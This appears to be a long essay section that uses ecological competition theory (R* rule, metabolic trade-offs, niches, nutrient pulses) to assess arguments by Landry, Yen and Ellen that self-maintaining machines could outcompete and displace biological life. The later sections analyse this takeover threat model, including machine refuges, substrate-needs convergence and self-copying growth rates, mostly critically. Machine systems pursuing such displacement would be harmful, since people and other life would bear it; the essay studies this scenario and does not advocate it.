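Pettersen and colleagues found that a high metabolic rate can help an animal withstand competition. But the animal must also find more food. A species' R* is the lowest level of the limiting resource at which its population can maintain itself. When species deplete a shared resource, the R* rule predicts that the one with the lowest R* will win.

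### How a slow grower can beat a fast one

Imagine two species of bacteria, A and B, living on sugar in a stirred tank. Fresh sugar solution flows in steadily, and the overflow carries cells away at a rate of 0.25 a day. Each population grows at the rate

growth per day = μR/(K + R) − m

where R is the concentration of sugar, μ is the fastest rate at which the cells can multiply, K is the concentration at which they multiply half as fast as that, and m is the rate of loss. Growth is zero at R*, which gives

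R* = mK/(μ − m)

Reuman, Holt and Yvon-Durocher, in *A metabolic perspective on competition and body size reductions with warming*, use a formula of the same form for algae competing for nutrients. For A and B it gives:

| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| μ (per day) | 2 | 1 |
| K | 10 | 1 |
| Growth at R = 20 | 1.08 a day | 0.70 a day |
| R* | 1.43 | 0.33 |

A is the heavier energy user when sugar is plentiful. If both species need the same amount of sugar to make a new cell, each A cell takes in 40% more sugar than each B cell at R = 20. Starting from equal numbers, A would outnumber B by 45 to one after ten days at that concentration.

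But the growing population uses up the sugar, and B grows faster once the concentration R falls below 8. At R = 1.43, A only replaces its losses, while B still doubles every two days. B overtakes A in less than two weeks and keeps lowering the sugar towards 0.33, where A's numbers halve about every four days.

Ecologists often test whether two species can coexist by checking whether each can increase from low numbers when the other is already established, as Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues (2025) explain in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*. Only B can invade a tank full of its competitor, so B excludes A.

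The result depends on the rate of loss. If the overflow carried away cells at 0.9 a day instead of 0.25, R* would be 8.2 for A and 9.0 for B, and A would win. Heavy losses favour fast growth because a population has to replace its members quickly just to maintain its size.

### Why the winner ends up with more power

If the incoming solution has a sugar concentration of 20, a settled population takes up whatever flows in minus whatever flows out:

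uptake per litre per day = 0.25 × (20 − R*)

This comes to 4.64 for A alone and 4.92 for B alone, so the winner takes in about 6% more energy. B's population took in almost nothing when it first entered A's tank. It ended up with the larger intake because it won, and because it leaves less sugar in the overflow. Someone who measured the two populations only after the contest might mistakenly count the 6% difference as support for the maximum power principle.

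A defender of the principle could reply that we should compare single cells at the sugar concentration where the two species compete. At R = 1.43, each B cell takes up 2.4 times as much sugar as each A cell, so B does have more power under the prevailing constraints. However, this holds for this pair only because both species lose cells at the same rate.

Suppose a third species, C, has the same μ and K as A but clings to the wall of the tank, so it loses cells at only 0.05 a day. Its R* is 0.26, lower than B's. In a tank that B has settled, each C cell takes up only about a quarter as much sugar as each B cell. C still increases slowly, because it loses so few cells, and eventually lowers the sugar to a level at which B can't survive.

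### Where the rule works, and where it doesn't

The R* rule has a good record in the laboratory. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* reports that about three-quarters of tests have supported the predictions of the wider theory behind the rule, and only two of 25 phytoplankton studies failed to support the theory strongly. Researchers measure R* for each species alone, so these tests avoid the circularity of many claims about maximum power.

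When two species have almost the same R*, neither should have much advantage. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* cites an experiment by Hansen and Hubbell in which two bacteria with similar R* values for the amino acid tryptophan coexisted. In the paper's own experiments, two kinds of phytoplankton with nearly equal R* values for phosphorus settled at the same mixture whatever their starting proportions. Chance alone would have let the mixture drift, so something was stabilising it. The paper's explanation is that the two species used different parts of the light spectrum.

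R* isn't a fixed property of a species either. It can change with temperature and with food quality. *Shifts in competition outcomes between two Daphnia species* modelled two water fleas eating algae. *Daphnia longispina* had the lower R* when the algae were rich in phosphorus, and *Daphnia magna* had the lower R* when they were poor in it. When food was scarce, the species with the lower R* led. When phosphorus-rich food was plentiful, *D. magna* led at first despite its higher R*, but later the two were about equally abundant.

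Whether the heavier energy user wins can depend on whether power is measured per cell or per gram. Reuman and colleagues draw on measurements of more than 200 phytoplankton species. In these data, a cell with a thousand times the volume of another has a top growth rate only about a seventh as high, and it needs about seven times the nutrient concentration to reach half of that rate. If losses are small, its R*, the lowest nutrient concentration at which its population can sustain itself, is about 50 times higher. The large cell uses more power in total, but the small one uses more per gram and is much the better competitor for scarce nutrients.

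A richer supply also feeds more predators. *Defense–competition trade‐offs shape prey eco‐evolutionary dynamics across environmental gradients* models prey that can invest in gathering food or in defense. When resources are scarce, predators are few, and the prey with the lowest R* exclude the rest. As the supply grows, predators multiply, and prey that are good only at finding food lose their advantage.

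The theory is harder to apply to trees than to microbes, because a tree can divide its energy between leaves, roots and wood. Ju and DeAngelis modelled trees that divided their energy differently and competed for nutrients and light at various rates of nutrient supply. The strategy that put the most energy into roots reduced nutrients to the lowest level, and a different strategy had the highest energy intake, but the trees that won followed neither.

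This result counts against both rules as general laws, though it comes from a model rather than a real forest. A likely reason is that trees compete by shading each other as well as by using up nutrients. A tall trunk takes a lot of energy to build, and a wood in which every tree stayed short would save that energy. But any tree that grew taller would shade its neighbours, so they have to grow taller too. The best competitor may therefore do rather badly by itself and win by making conditions worse for the others.

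Plants can also win by improving local conditions. Ju and DeAngelis (2010), in *Nutrient fluxes at the landscape level*, considered places where vegetation draws in outside nutrients at a rate proportional to its biomass, as when birds feed elsewhere and roost in a clump of trees. With enough of this inflow, the most productive plants raised the local nutrient level as high as possible instead of lowering it. The R* rule remained only as a special case.

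### What happens when food arrives in pulses?

The tank had a steady inflow. Suppose instead that A and B grow in a flask with a sugar concentration of 20 until they have used it all, and that someone then moves 1% of the culture into a fresh flask and repeats the process. If no cells die in between, the ratio of A to B more than triples with each transfer while A is rare, and about doubles once A is common. A now excludes B, though neither species has changed, because most growth happens while sugar is abundant. B's ability to live on traces of sugar matters only briefly before the sugar runs out.

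In *Pulsed, continuous or somewhere in between?*, Letten and Ludington (2023) simulated five species competing for five resources. They made 100 random sets of competitors in which faster-growing species were worse at using scarce resources, and another 100 without this trade-off. Each set received the same total amount of resources, either continuously or in pulses between half an hour and 24 hours apart. The fastest doubling times were between 21 and 52 minutes.

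With the trade-off, pulses only four hours apart left almost completely different survivors than a continuous supply did. Without it, about 40% of the species that survived under continuous supply or daily pulses survived under both. Continuous supply favoured species that could grow on scarce resources, while widely spaced pulses favoured species with high maximum growth rates. More species coexisted at intermediate intervals. Letten and Ludington cite two laboratory experiments that agree with this pattern. We can't predict the winner from a species' power and efficiency unless we also know the timing of the supply.

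Long gaps between pulses can return the advantage to the frugal user. *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* models microbes for which faster growth in a feast comes with faster death in a famine. If A's death rate in an empty flask were 0.05 a day higher than B's, waiting about two weeks before each transfer would cancel the gain A makes when it is common.

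### Fast and thrifty ways to use sugar

Many microbes can get energy from sugar in a fast, wasteful way or a slow, efficient one. Respiration, the slower way, uses oxygen to break sugar down completely. Fermentation, the faster way, stops partway and leaves a product such as alcohol. *Food environments select microorganisms based on selfish energetic behavior* reports that baker's yeast gets 32 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, from each molecule of glucose by respiration and 2 by fermentation. Yeast often ferments even when it has enough oxygen to respire.

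Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways*, explained how such waste could evolve. Suppose a respiring cell uses one molecule of glucose per unit of time and makes 32 molecules of ATP, while a fermenting cell uses 20 and makes 40. If a flask holds equal numbers of both, with 2,100 molecules of glucose for each pair, the glucose lasts for 100 units of time. Ignoring growth, each fermenter makes 4,000 molecules of ATP, more than the 3,200 each respirer makes. But in a flask of respirers alone, with the same amount of glucose per cell, each would have made 33,600.

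A cell that respires gains little by saving sugar in a flask with millions of others, because its neighbours eat what it leaves. Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore describe slow, high-yield metabolism as a form of cooperation. They argue that it can evolve where cells stay in place, because the sugar a cell saves then goes mostly to itself and its relatives.

Bachmann, Fischlechner and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, tested what happens when a shared resource becomes private. As *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes* explains, the ordinary strain of the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* gets two molecules of ATP from each glucose when sugar is abundant. A mutant that lacks one of its enzymes gets three but grows more slowly. When the researchers enclosed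 the cells in separate droplets, each with its own food, the mutant became more common with every transfer. A fast-growing cell could use up the sugar in its own droplet sooner, but it couldn't reach the sugar in other droplets. The best strategy therefore depended on which cells had access to the sugar rather than on thermodynamics.

Thermodynamics explains why the trade-off between rate and yield must appear at some point. A reaction runs because it releases free energy, and a cell that captured nearly all of that energy would leave almost nothing to drive the reaction forward. The reaction would slow down, like Atwood's machine when the baskets are almost balanced. *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* makes this point but adds that researchers haven't observed the trade-off in every case. Cells far from the limit may be able to improve both rate and yield, as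 Glazier found for many animals.

The heavier energy user isn't always obvious. Fermenting a glucose molecule to alcohol releases only about a twelfth as much free energy as respiring it, because most of the energy stays in the alcohol. The fermenter in the example takes in 20 times as much sugar as the respirer but uses only about 1.7 times as much free energy.

In *A Trade-off between Force and Flow*, Droste, Remeijer and colleagues (2025) ask whether a microbe could grow faster while producing less entropy per gram. Cells control their reactions through enzymes, so a cell could switch to a pathway that releases less energy per step and still speed it up by making more of its enzymes. They worked out when this would reduce entropy production and applied three models to data on yeast, but the data weren't good enough to tell whether it happens. If it does, some faster-growing microbes dissipate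 less per gram than slower ones.

### Do high-power species have a lasting advantage?

Species differ enormously in how much power they use, which is odd if more power usually wins. A four-tonne elephant is 160,000 times as heavy as a 25-gram mouse. By the common rule that an animal's power use rises with its mass to the exponent 3/4, the elephant uses 8,000 times as much power in total but only a twentieth as much per gram. If lifespan rises with the fourth root of mass, the elephant also lives 20 times as long, so the two animals use the same amount of energy per gram over a lifetime.

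James Brown, Charles Hall and Richard Sibly (2018) found a related balance across plants, animals and microbes, and called it the equal fitness paradigm. Small, warm organisms produce new tissue quickly over short generations, while large, cold ones produce it slowly over long generations. Dry tissue holds about 22 kilojoules per gram in nearly all of them, and roughly 10–50% of what they produce goes into offspring that survive. Species therefore pass on about the same amount of energy per gram each generation, and none has a built-in lasting advantage. Hall is himself a leading defender of the maximum power principle.

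The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. It includes only species that have survived until now, and a population that lasts must on average replace itself, whatever its power. Fitness is also only approximately equal across these species. In Hardin's bank example, the difference between 2% and 2.01% interest was enough to decide the outcome, and a range of 10–50% could hide much larger differences. Even if established species are equally fit, a newcomer that escapes the trade-off could still outcompete them.

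### Power as a weapon

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij makes the strongest historical case for high power. In *Evolution and Escalation* (1987) and *The Evolution of Power* (2023), he argues that an organism's enemies, both predators and competitors, are the main source of natural selection. Powerful enemies can chase, crush or displace other organisms, which must adapt or live where those enemies rarely go. As crabs and fish became better at breaking shells, for example, many snails evolved thicker shells with narrower openings. Stalked sea lilies, which once lived in shallow seas, now survive only in deeper water.

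Chasing rivals away from food is interference competition, which the R* rule doesn't cover, and it helps only where the food supply is rich enough. Suppose a bird spends 3 kilojoules a day chasing intruders from a patch of flowers. If this saves it 5 kilojoules of searching, it gains 2 kilojoules. In a poor patch where guarding saves only 1 kilojoule, a bird that ignores intruders does better.

Vermeij recognises this limit. He links the main bursts of escalation to periods when volcanic activity made the seas more productive, and he expects less powerful species to persist where food is scarce. The sea lilies fit this account, since they disappeared from shallow water but survived in deeper water.

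Cold seas give a clearer test, because temperature changes the power of some competitors much more than others. In *Metabolic asymmetry and the global diversity of marine predators*, John Grady and colleagues (2019) compiled data on 998 species of sharks, fish, reptiles, mammals and birds. Most animal groups have more species towards the equator, but marine mammals and seabirds have the most in cold and temperate seas. After adjusting for the water's productivity, Grady and colleagues found that marine mammals' total prey consumption rose 80-fold from the equator to the poles.

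They explain this by body temperature. A seal's muscles stay warm in cold water, so it can swim about as fast there as in the tropics. Most fish are as cold as the water around them. If a fish's muscles slow by half for every 10 °C of cooling, a 20 °C drop leaves it with a quarter of its tropical speed. The seal needs much more food to stay warm, but slow fish are easier to catch and are weaker competitors. In warm water the fish are fast too, and they need much less food than the seal.

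Grady and colleagues compared regions rather than running experiments, so other differences between warm and cold seas may contribute. Even so, the seal's advantage comes from the gap in power between it and the fish, and that gap changes while the seal's own power stays much the same. The fish also persist, and warm-blooded predators would starve if they excluded all of their prey.

A powerful species can also succeed by opening up a new energy supply. Gilbert (2019), in *Natural reward as the fundamental macroevolutionary force*, argues that Darwin's theory assumes scarce resources, whereas most of the Sun's energy reaches no living thing. The first organisms to exploit a new supply get a temporary monopoly and can keep later arrivals out. This resembles Lotka's point about unused free energy, but the reward goes to the first user, which need not be the heaviest. An untapped supply also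 relieves competition only for organisms that can reach it, so two seedlings under the same tree still compete for light even though most sunlight misses the Earth.

### Which conditions favour which strategy?

| | The heavier user tends to win when | The frugal user tends to win when |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | food arrives in large pulses | food arrives steadily and competitors keep it scarce |
| Access | everyone draws on one store and some can drain it quickly | each has a store of its own |
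| Sources | extra power opens a supply that nobody uses yet | competitors already use every supply they can reach |
| Losses | all the competitors lose members quickly | a competitor can cut its own losses, or shortages are long |
| Contact | competitors can fight, shade or eat each other, and the gain pays for it | they affect each other only by using up the resource |

The advantage can shift over time from heavy energy users to frugal ones. On newly cleared ground, for example, Hall and McWhirter expect fast-spreading plants to give way to more efficient ones. Gianinetti holds that systems that accumulate free energy fastest prevail for a while, but those that accumulate it stably dominate in the long run. Fast growers can still hold a riverbank indefinitely if it floods every few years, because each flood interrupts the shift to more efficient plants.

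### Did energy let people displace wild mammals?

Landry compares people facing machines with wild animals facing roads, farms and cities, a case in which the heavier energy user seems to win. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts from fuels, electricity and other sources, or roughly 2,400 watts per person, whereas a human body runs on about 100 watts.

People and their livestock have displaced most wild mammals, measured by mass. In *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023), Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that wild land mammals weigh about 20 million tonnes in total and marine mammals about 40 million. People weigh about 390 million tonnes and their livestock about 630 million. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo (2018) estimated that the total mass of wild mammals is about a sixth of what it was before people began to drive large species extinct.

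Much of this began long before fossil fuels. More than 150 genera of large animals, weighing at least 44 kilograms, lived on the continents 50,000 years ago, and at least 97 of them were gone by 10,000 years ago. Researchers still argue over how much of the loss was due to climate and how much to hunting. The human role is clearer in New Zealand, where Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300 and wiped out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within about two centuries. The islands then had no more than a few thousand people, who had no engines or metal tools.

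Those hunters didn't need much power. By the 3/4 rule, a six-tonne mammoth used about 2,300 watts at rest, as much as 28 resting people. Suppose a herd of 10,000 can grow by at most 4% a year. If hunters kill 400 a year, the herd can stay the same size, but if they kill 500, it disappears within about 40 years. The extra hundred kills a year take very little energy. They are enough to wipe out the herd because mammoths bred slowly, and because hunters who could also live on fish, plants and smaller game did not starve as mammoths became rare.

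Fire complicates this because it gave early hunters energy from outside their bodies. A campfire that burns a kilogram of wood an hour releases over 4,000 watts, more than the mammoth used, and people also burned land to drive game and clear vegetation. But most of a campfire's heat went into the air, and fire was useful in hunting because people knew where and when to light it.

Fuel mattered more later. Whalers in rowing boats could rarely catch blue and fin whales, which swim fast and usually sink when killed. Steam-powered catchers and explosive harpoons made these whales much easier to catch in the late nineteenth century, and twentieth-century whalers killed nearly three million whales of all kinds. Greenspoon and colleagues (2025) estimate that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in total in 1850 and weigh less than half that now. Tractors and artificial fertiliser have let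 people farm more land and feed far more livestock.

Energy use alone does not easily explain the spread of livestock. A cow uses about as much power as a bison of the same size, yet cattle replaced bison across the North American plains. Cattle spread because people owned them, bred them and shot or fenced out their competitors. Fossil energy made the change faster and larger, but people used it to favor the animals they wanted to keep.

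People have also stopped displacing some animals without using less energy. Humpback whales in the south-western Atlantic had fallen to about 450 by the 1950s. The International Whaling Commission protected humpbacks in the 1960s and halted commercial whaling of all large whales from 1986. That humpback population has since recovered to about 25,000, while humanity's energy use has roughly doubled since 1986.

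## Does a wider operating range give a competitive advantage?

Machines can work in places that would kill a person, and Yen and Ellen treat this as a competitive advantage separate from power. Their claims about range mix up three things: the conditions a system can survive, the conditions in which it performs best, and the conditions needed to build it. Yen partly separates these in a footnote to *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, writing that silicon machines would need a lot of heat to grow or repair themselves but would run better in the cold. Ellen does not separate them in *The Control Problem*, where a single claim covers both the extremes that hardware can withstand and those it needs.

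### What a chip withstands and what it needs

A computer chip meets very different temperatures at different stages of its life:

| Stage | Typical temperature |
|---|---|
| Turning quartz into crude silicon | about 2,000 °C |
| Melting pure silicon to grow a crystal | 1,414 °C |
| Growing insulating layers on slices of the crystal | 800 to 1,200 °C |
| Storing the finished chip, switched off | −65 to 150 °C |
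| Running a chip made for cars | −40 to 125 °C |
| Running an ordinary chip | 0 to 70 °C |
| Air entering the computers in a data centre | 18 to 27 °C |

The storage and running figures are common manufacturers' ratings. The range for cars is one grade of AEC-Q100, the car industry's test standard for chips, and the data-centre range is a recommendation from ASHRAE, an American engineering society.

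Manufacturing a chip at high temperatures doesn't give it a wide operating range, because the finished chip could not survive the same process. The solder that holds it in place melts at around 220 °C, and leaking current can stop ordinary silicon circuits from working before they get that hot.

Chip factories confine the heat they need to small chambers, and the buildings around those chambers are kept at about 21 °C. The machines that print the circuit patterns hold their temperature steady to within a small fraction of a degree. The silicon must contain no more than about one foreign atom in a billion, and the strictest class of clean room allows at most ten particles of 0.1 micrometres or larger per cubic metre of air. A machine system that replaces its own chips must include such a factory, so it can sustain itself only where it can maintain these conditions.

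Chips also need cooling while they run, because they turn nearly all their power into heat, and some AI processors draw more than 1,000 watts each. In surveys by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, the average centre draws more than 1.5 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, and cooling uses much of the difference.

Living things also withstand more than Yen's contrast suggests. Different microbes grow at temperatures from about −15 °C in salty permafrost water to 122 °C near deep-sea vents, a range not much narrower than a car chip's. Dried tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long, have survived the vacuum of space. Each species has a much narrower range than life as a whole, just as each kind of chip has a much narrower range than electronics as a whole. NASA engineers have run simple silicon carbide circuits for weeks at about 460 °C, the surface temperature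 of Venus. Landry himself said on The Jim Rutt Show that whatever replaced life would, if anything, be far more fragile on galactic timescales.

### Where a species could live and where it does

In ecology, a species' niche is the set of conditions and resources that allow it to maintain itself. In 1957 G. Evelyn Hutchinson distinguished the fundamental niche, where a species could live if no other species interfered, from the realised niche, where it lives given the effects of competitors and other species.

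In experiments published in 1961, Joseph Connell showed that a species that tolerates a wider range of conditions can still lose to a competitor. He studied two barnacles on a Scottish shore, *Chthamalus*, which lived high on the rocks, and *Balanus*, which lived lower down. *Balanus* could not spread upwards because it dried out at low tide. *Chthamalus* could live in both places, and it did well on the lower rocks when Connell removed *Balanus*. Where he left *Balanus* alone, it grew faster than *Chthamalus* and smothered, undercut or crushed it, which confined *Chthamalus* to the higher rocks that *Balanus* couldn't use.

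According to Reuman and colleagues, biologists often think that cold sets the northern limit of a northern-hemisphere species' range and competition sets the southern one. Thomas Park's experiments with flour beetles show that competition can eliminate a species even in conditions it tolerates. Each of his two species, kept alone, persisted at every temperature he tested. When they were kept together, *Tribolium castaneum* always won at 34 °C in humid air, while *Tribolium confusum* won about 70% of the time at 24 °C.

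### Do generalists pay for their range?

A generalist is a species that can live across a wide range of conditions, while a specialist needs a narrow range. Suppose two algae both grow best at 25 °C, the specialist at a rate of 1.0 per day and the generalist at 0.7. Both rates fall linearly as the water gets warmer or colder, reaching zero at 15 and 35 °C for the specialist and at 5 and 45 °C for the generalist. The generalist can live across twice the temperature range, but the specialist grows faster between about 20 and 30 °C.

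Changing temperatures can give the generalist the advantage. If the water spends half its days at 25 °C and half at 13 °C, where the specialist's population shrinks by 0.2 a day, the specialist's growth rate averages 0.40 a day and the generalist's 0.49. The value of a wide range therefore depends on how often conditions fall outside the narrow one.

The example assumes that the generalist's wider range comes with slower growth at 25 °C, but this trade-off doesn't always occur. In a 2007 study, Albert Bennett and Richard Lenski kept 24 lines of the bacterium *E. coli* at 20 °C for 2,000 generations. On average the bacteria became better competitors at 20 °C and worse ones at 40 °C, but some lines improved at 20 °C with no detectable loss at 40 °C. Reuman and colleagues point out that if one species does better at every temperature, the other can last only where the better one hasn't arrived.

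Electronics that tolerate a wider range of conditions often perform worse. The main computer on NASA's Perseverance rover has a processor built to withstand radiation and large temperature swings, and it runs at up to 200 megahertz. Ingenuity, the small helicopter that travelled to Mars with the rover, carried a phone processor that ran more than ten times as fast. Heaters helped that processor work on Mars for nearly three years. Engineers can often choose between a tolerant part and a delicate one with protection, but the protection uses energy.

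### Two diatoms and a change of temperature

Tilman, Mattson and Langer (1981), in *Competition and nutrient kinetics along a temperature gradient*, tested whether measurements on species grown alone could predict the winner at different temperatures. They used two freshwater diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Synedra ulna*. Diatoms are microscopic algae that build shells of silica, so both species needed dissolved silicate. (They build those shells in cold water, far below the 500 °C at which Yen's silica reactions begin.)

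The measurements predicted that *Asterionella* would displace *Synedra* below 20 °C and that *Synedra* would win above it. Competition experiments between 8 and 24 °C matched these predictions. The outcome depends on each species' maximum growth rate and the silicate concentration at which it grows at half that rate.

| | *Asterionella* | *Synedra* |
|---|---|---|
| Top growth rate at 13 °C | 0.80 a day | 0.75 a day |
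| Top growth rate at 24 °C | 0.66 a day | 0.75 a day |
| Silicate for half that rate at 13 °C | 2.1 micromolar | 5.0 micromolar |
| Silicate for half that rate at 24 °C | 10 micromolar | 5.0 micromolar |

If each population loses 0.1 of its cells a day, the R* formula gives the lowest silicate concentration on which it can maintain itself. At 13 °C this is about 0.3 micromolar for *Asterionella* and 0.8 for *Synedra*. At 24 °C it is about 1.8 for *Asterionella* and still 0.8 for *Synedra*. (These figures leave out a small minimum concentration that the researchers also included in their growth model.)

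Between 13 and 24 °C, *Synedra* began to win because *Asterionella* became worse at using scarce silicate, not because *Synedra* became a better competitor. If *Asterionella* had kept its low silicate requirement, it would have needed only about 0.4 micromolar at 24 °C and would still have won, despite its slower maximum growth rate.

At 20 °C, Tilman and colleagues found no significant difference in silicate needs, yet *Synedra* won regardless of the starting numbers. A difference too small to measure could explain this, since even a slight advantage decides the outcome if it lasts long enough. Something other than silicate could also explain it.

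Temperature does not always change which species wins. Stelzer (2006) explains this using the threshold food level, the amount of food at which growth just balances losses. If two species' thresholds change in parallel as the temperature changes, the same species should win throughout, but if the thresholds cross, as they did for the diatoms, each species should win on one side of the crossing. Stelzer cites measurements of four water fleas of different sizes whose thresholds changed in parallel.

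### Six algae in fifteen pairs

The reversal between *Ankistrodesmus* and *Chlorella* comes from the experiments in *Metabolic traits predict the effects of warming on phytoplankton competition*, which varied nutrients as well as temperature. The researchers first grew each of six species of freshwater green algae alone at five temperatures and 13 phosphate concentrations. They then grew all 15 possible pairs together at 15 and 25 °C and at three phosphate concentrations, with six replicates of each combination.

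Their model correctly predicted the leader in 72% of the 361 usable contests, where guessing would get about half right. Thirty-nine cases allowed a comparison of the same pair at both temperatures, and the leader changed in 16 of them. The model predicted six of the seven reversals at the highest phosphate concentration, three of the seven at the middle concentration, and neither of the two at the lowest.

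*Scenedesmus* was the closest to a temperature generalist, because its maximum growth rate barely changed between 15 and 35 °C. Yet the leading species changed with temperature in five of the 14 comparisons that included it. A species whose growth rate stays steady can gain or lose the lead when its competitors grow slower or faster.

Other species led under all conditions. *Monoraphidium* beat *Raphidocelis* at both temperatures and every phosphate concentration. In pairs like this, the winner often had a higher maximum growth rate even at 15 °C, so succeeding in one set of conditions did not mean failing in another. But the winner's advantage came from growing faster throughout the conditions both species could tolerate, rather than from tolerating conditions the other could not.

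These results are less reliable than those for the diatoms. In trials on known mixtures, the method for telling the species apart identified only 78% of cells correctly. Predictions involving *Raphidocelis* were right in only 52% of cases, possibly because the species harmed each other directly, for example with toxins. The model also describes competition between two small populations with plenty of room to grow, whereas R* concerns which one remains after they have used up most of the nutrient, so the species leading after 14 days might not have been the eventual survivor.

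### A refuge or a separate home?

A wide range can help a population survive a disaster and return afterwards. If a cold spell kills the specialist alga, the generalist can take over the whole lake before the specialist drifts back in. Ellen similarly argues that bombing the whole planet to stop machines would harm human survival more than machine survival, provided the machines had enough spare capacity for maintenance and production.

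Any competitive advantage from a wider operating range depends mostly on the conditions in which a machine system can manufacture. A chip can lie in a desert for decades, but unlike a seed it cannot grow into anything when conditions improve. A refuge is therefore useful to a machine system only if the system can repair and build machines there, or store enough spare parts there to restart production elsewhere.

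Near the Moon's equator, the surface reaches about 120 °C by day and falls to about −130 °C at night, both well outside the operating range of an ordinary chip. India's Chandrayaan-3 lander and rover shut down for the two-week lunar night in September 2023 and never restarted. Cooling is also difficult, even at night, because there is no air to carry heat away. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates at most about 920 watts per square metre, counting both faces, so a 1,000-watt processor would need more than a square metre of panel.

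*Engineering a lunar photolithoautotroph to thrive on the moon* (Ellery, 2018) describes a machine that would copy itself on the moon from local rock, using sunlight for energy. Ellery noted that no engineered machine could yet do this. His design uses a short list of materials, including iron, nickel, tungsten, glass, silicone plastic and water. Its computer would use vacuum tubes, the bulky glass switches that computers had before transistors. Vacuum tubes can be made without a chip factory.

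Ellery contrasts engineering materials, which take high temperatures to make, with biological materials, which organisms make at moderate temperatures using catalysts. Even a lunar machine would need some of the light elements that life uses, and these are scarce on the Moon. Lunar soil contains about 120 parts per million of hydrogen on average, from the solar wind. Heating the soil to 600 °C releases about three-quarters of such trapped gases, so collecting one kilogram of hydrogen would require heating roughly 11 tonnes of soil.

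If such machines worked, their range would separate them from life, so they would take no water, soil or sunlight from any organism on Earth. Ellery also mentions a 1956 proposal for an "artificial living plant" that would have copied itself on Earth from air, water and soil. That machine could compete with real plants even if it tolerated a much narrower range of conditions than the lunar one, because it would use the same places and materials. Hardin does not count populations that live in different places as complete competitors. Yen's claim that silicon and carbon life need different environments is therefore, taken alone, a reason to expect less competition between them.

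Ellen argues that some machines would stay on Earth rather than leave for space, because leaving takes resources and selection would favour machines that spent those resources on reproducing here. He compares expecting them all to leave to expecting every member of an invasive species in Australia to move to another island. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks people will be safe because the machines will go to space. But the harm he describes would happen on Earth, so the machines' ability to work on the Moon would not contribute to it.

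### Changing the environment that others share

Landry's main answer to the prospect of separation is that machines would change the environment they share with biology. In Ellen's account of substrate-needs convergence, selection among machine parts shifts that environment, without any plan, towards conditions that suit the parts.

Some organisms do outcompete others by tolerating a wider range of conditions. Fresh grape juice contains many kinds of yeast, but most of them die or stop growing as alcohol builds up. *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, the usual wine yeast, can tolerate around 15% alcohol, and it takes over because it also produces much of the alcohol that stops the others.

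Landry's answer changes the premise about range. Machines that worked well in almost any conditions would gain little from changing the Earth. The pressure to change it comes from needing particular conditions, and that need is stronger when the range is narrow. But a wide tolerance still matters because it lets machines keep working amid pollution that would harm people.

Machines that need particular conditions can create them in an enclosure rather than across the whole planet. Yen suggests that machines might reduce the oxygen around them to prevent rust. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> kilograms of oxygen, and removing it all by rusting iron would take about 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> kilograms of iron, or about 1.5 million years of steel production at today's rate. Paint or a sealed room full of nitrogen would protect the parts with far less effort.

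Ellen's point about unplanned effects still holds despite this objection, because pollution can spread without helping the machines. Chip factories clean their equipment with nitrogen trifluoride, a gas that warms the climate roughly 17,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. Many factories destroy most of the gas before it escapes, which costs money and doesn't improve the chips. They do it because people want a stable climate, and machines running the same factories would need a comparable reason to continue.

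## How fast could machines grow on the energy they capture?

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler warned that self-copying artificial plants could outcompete real ones, "crowding the biosphere with an inedible foliage", even if their leaves were no more efficient than the solar cells of the time. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) quotes this warning before calculating how fast self-copying machines could consume the living world. Drexler compares efficiency, but how fast such a plant spreads also depends on its upkeep and the energy needed to build a copy.

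### Solar cells and leaves

Drexler was right that solar cells convert much more of the light that reaches them than crops or algae do. Commercial silicon panels have improved from about 17% to just under 25% efficiency in ten years (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026, *Photovoltaics Report*). Crops typically store no more than 1% of a year's sunlight as harvestable biomass, and algae in bioreactors store about 3% (Blankenship, Tiede and Barber, 2011, *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*). Sunlight at the Earth's surface averages about 170 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons, so a square metre of panel can deliver up to 43 watts, and a square metre of crop about 1.7.

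This comparison overstates the panel's advantage, because a plant stores the energy it captures and a panel doesn't. Blankenship and colleagues therefore compared plants with panels that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which takes almost the same free energy as photosynthesis. For the 18%-efficient panels of 2011, they estimated an overall efficiency of 10–11% after equipment losses. The same calculation with a 25%-efficient panel gives 13–15%, still far above a crop's efficiency.

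Leaves also have less room to improve. Photosynthesis can use only about half of the energy in sunlight, and a leaf loses most of that half to reflection, heat and its own chemistry. *Here comes the sun* (2022) estimates that a plant could store at most about 5% of the energy in sunlight. According to Fraunhofer ISE (2026), a German solar research institute, the theoretical limit for a silicon cell is 29.4%, and adding a layer of perovskite, a second light-absorbing material, raises it to 43.3%.

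A plant spends much of its energy on maintaining and copying itself, which no solar panel can do. Solar cells can also supply energy to living things. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) compares crops with edible microbes grown on solar power.

### From power to growth

If a system spends all its spare energy on copying itself, its growth rate is

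growth rate = (power captured − upkeep) / energy needed to build a copy

Here "power captured" means the power left after conversion, such as a panel's electricity or the energy in the sugar algae make. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, if each new part starts work as soon as it is ready.

The following example compares a square metre of machine with a square metre of algae. The first, second and fourth rows are assumptions, and the others follow from them.

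| | Machine | Algae |
|---|---|---|
| Power captured | 43 W | 2.5 W |
| Upkeep | 8 W | 1 W |
| Power left for growth | 35 W | 1.5 W |
| Energy to build another square metre | 5,000 MJ | 1 MJ |
| Growth rate | 22% a year | 13% a day |
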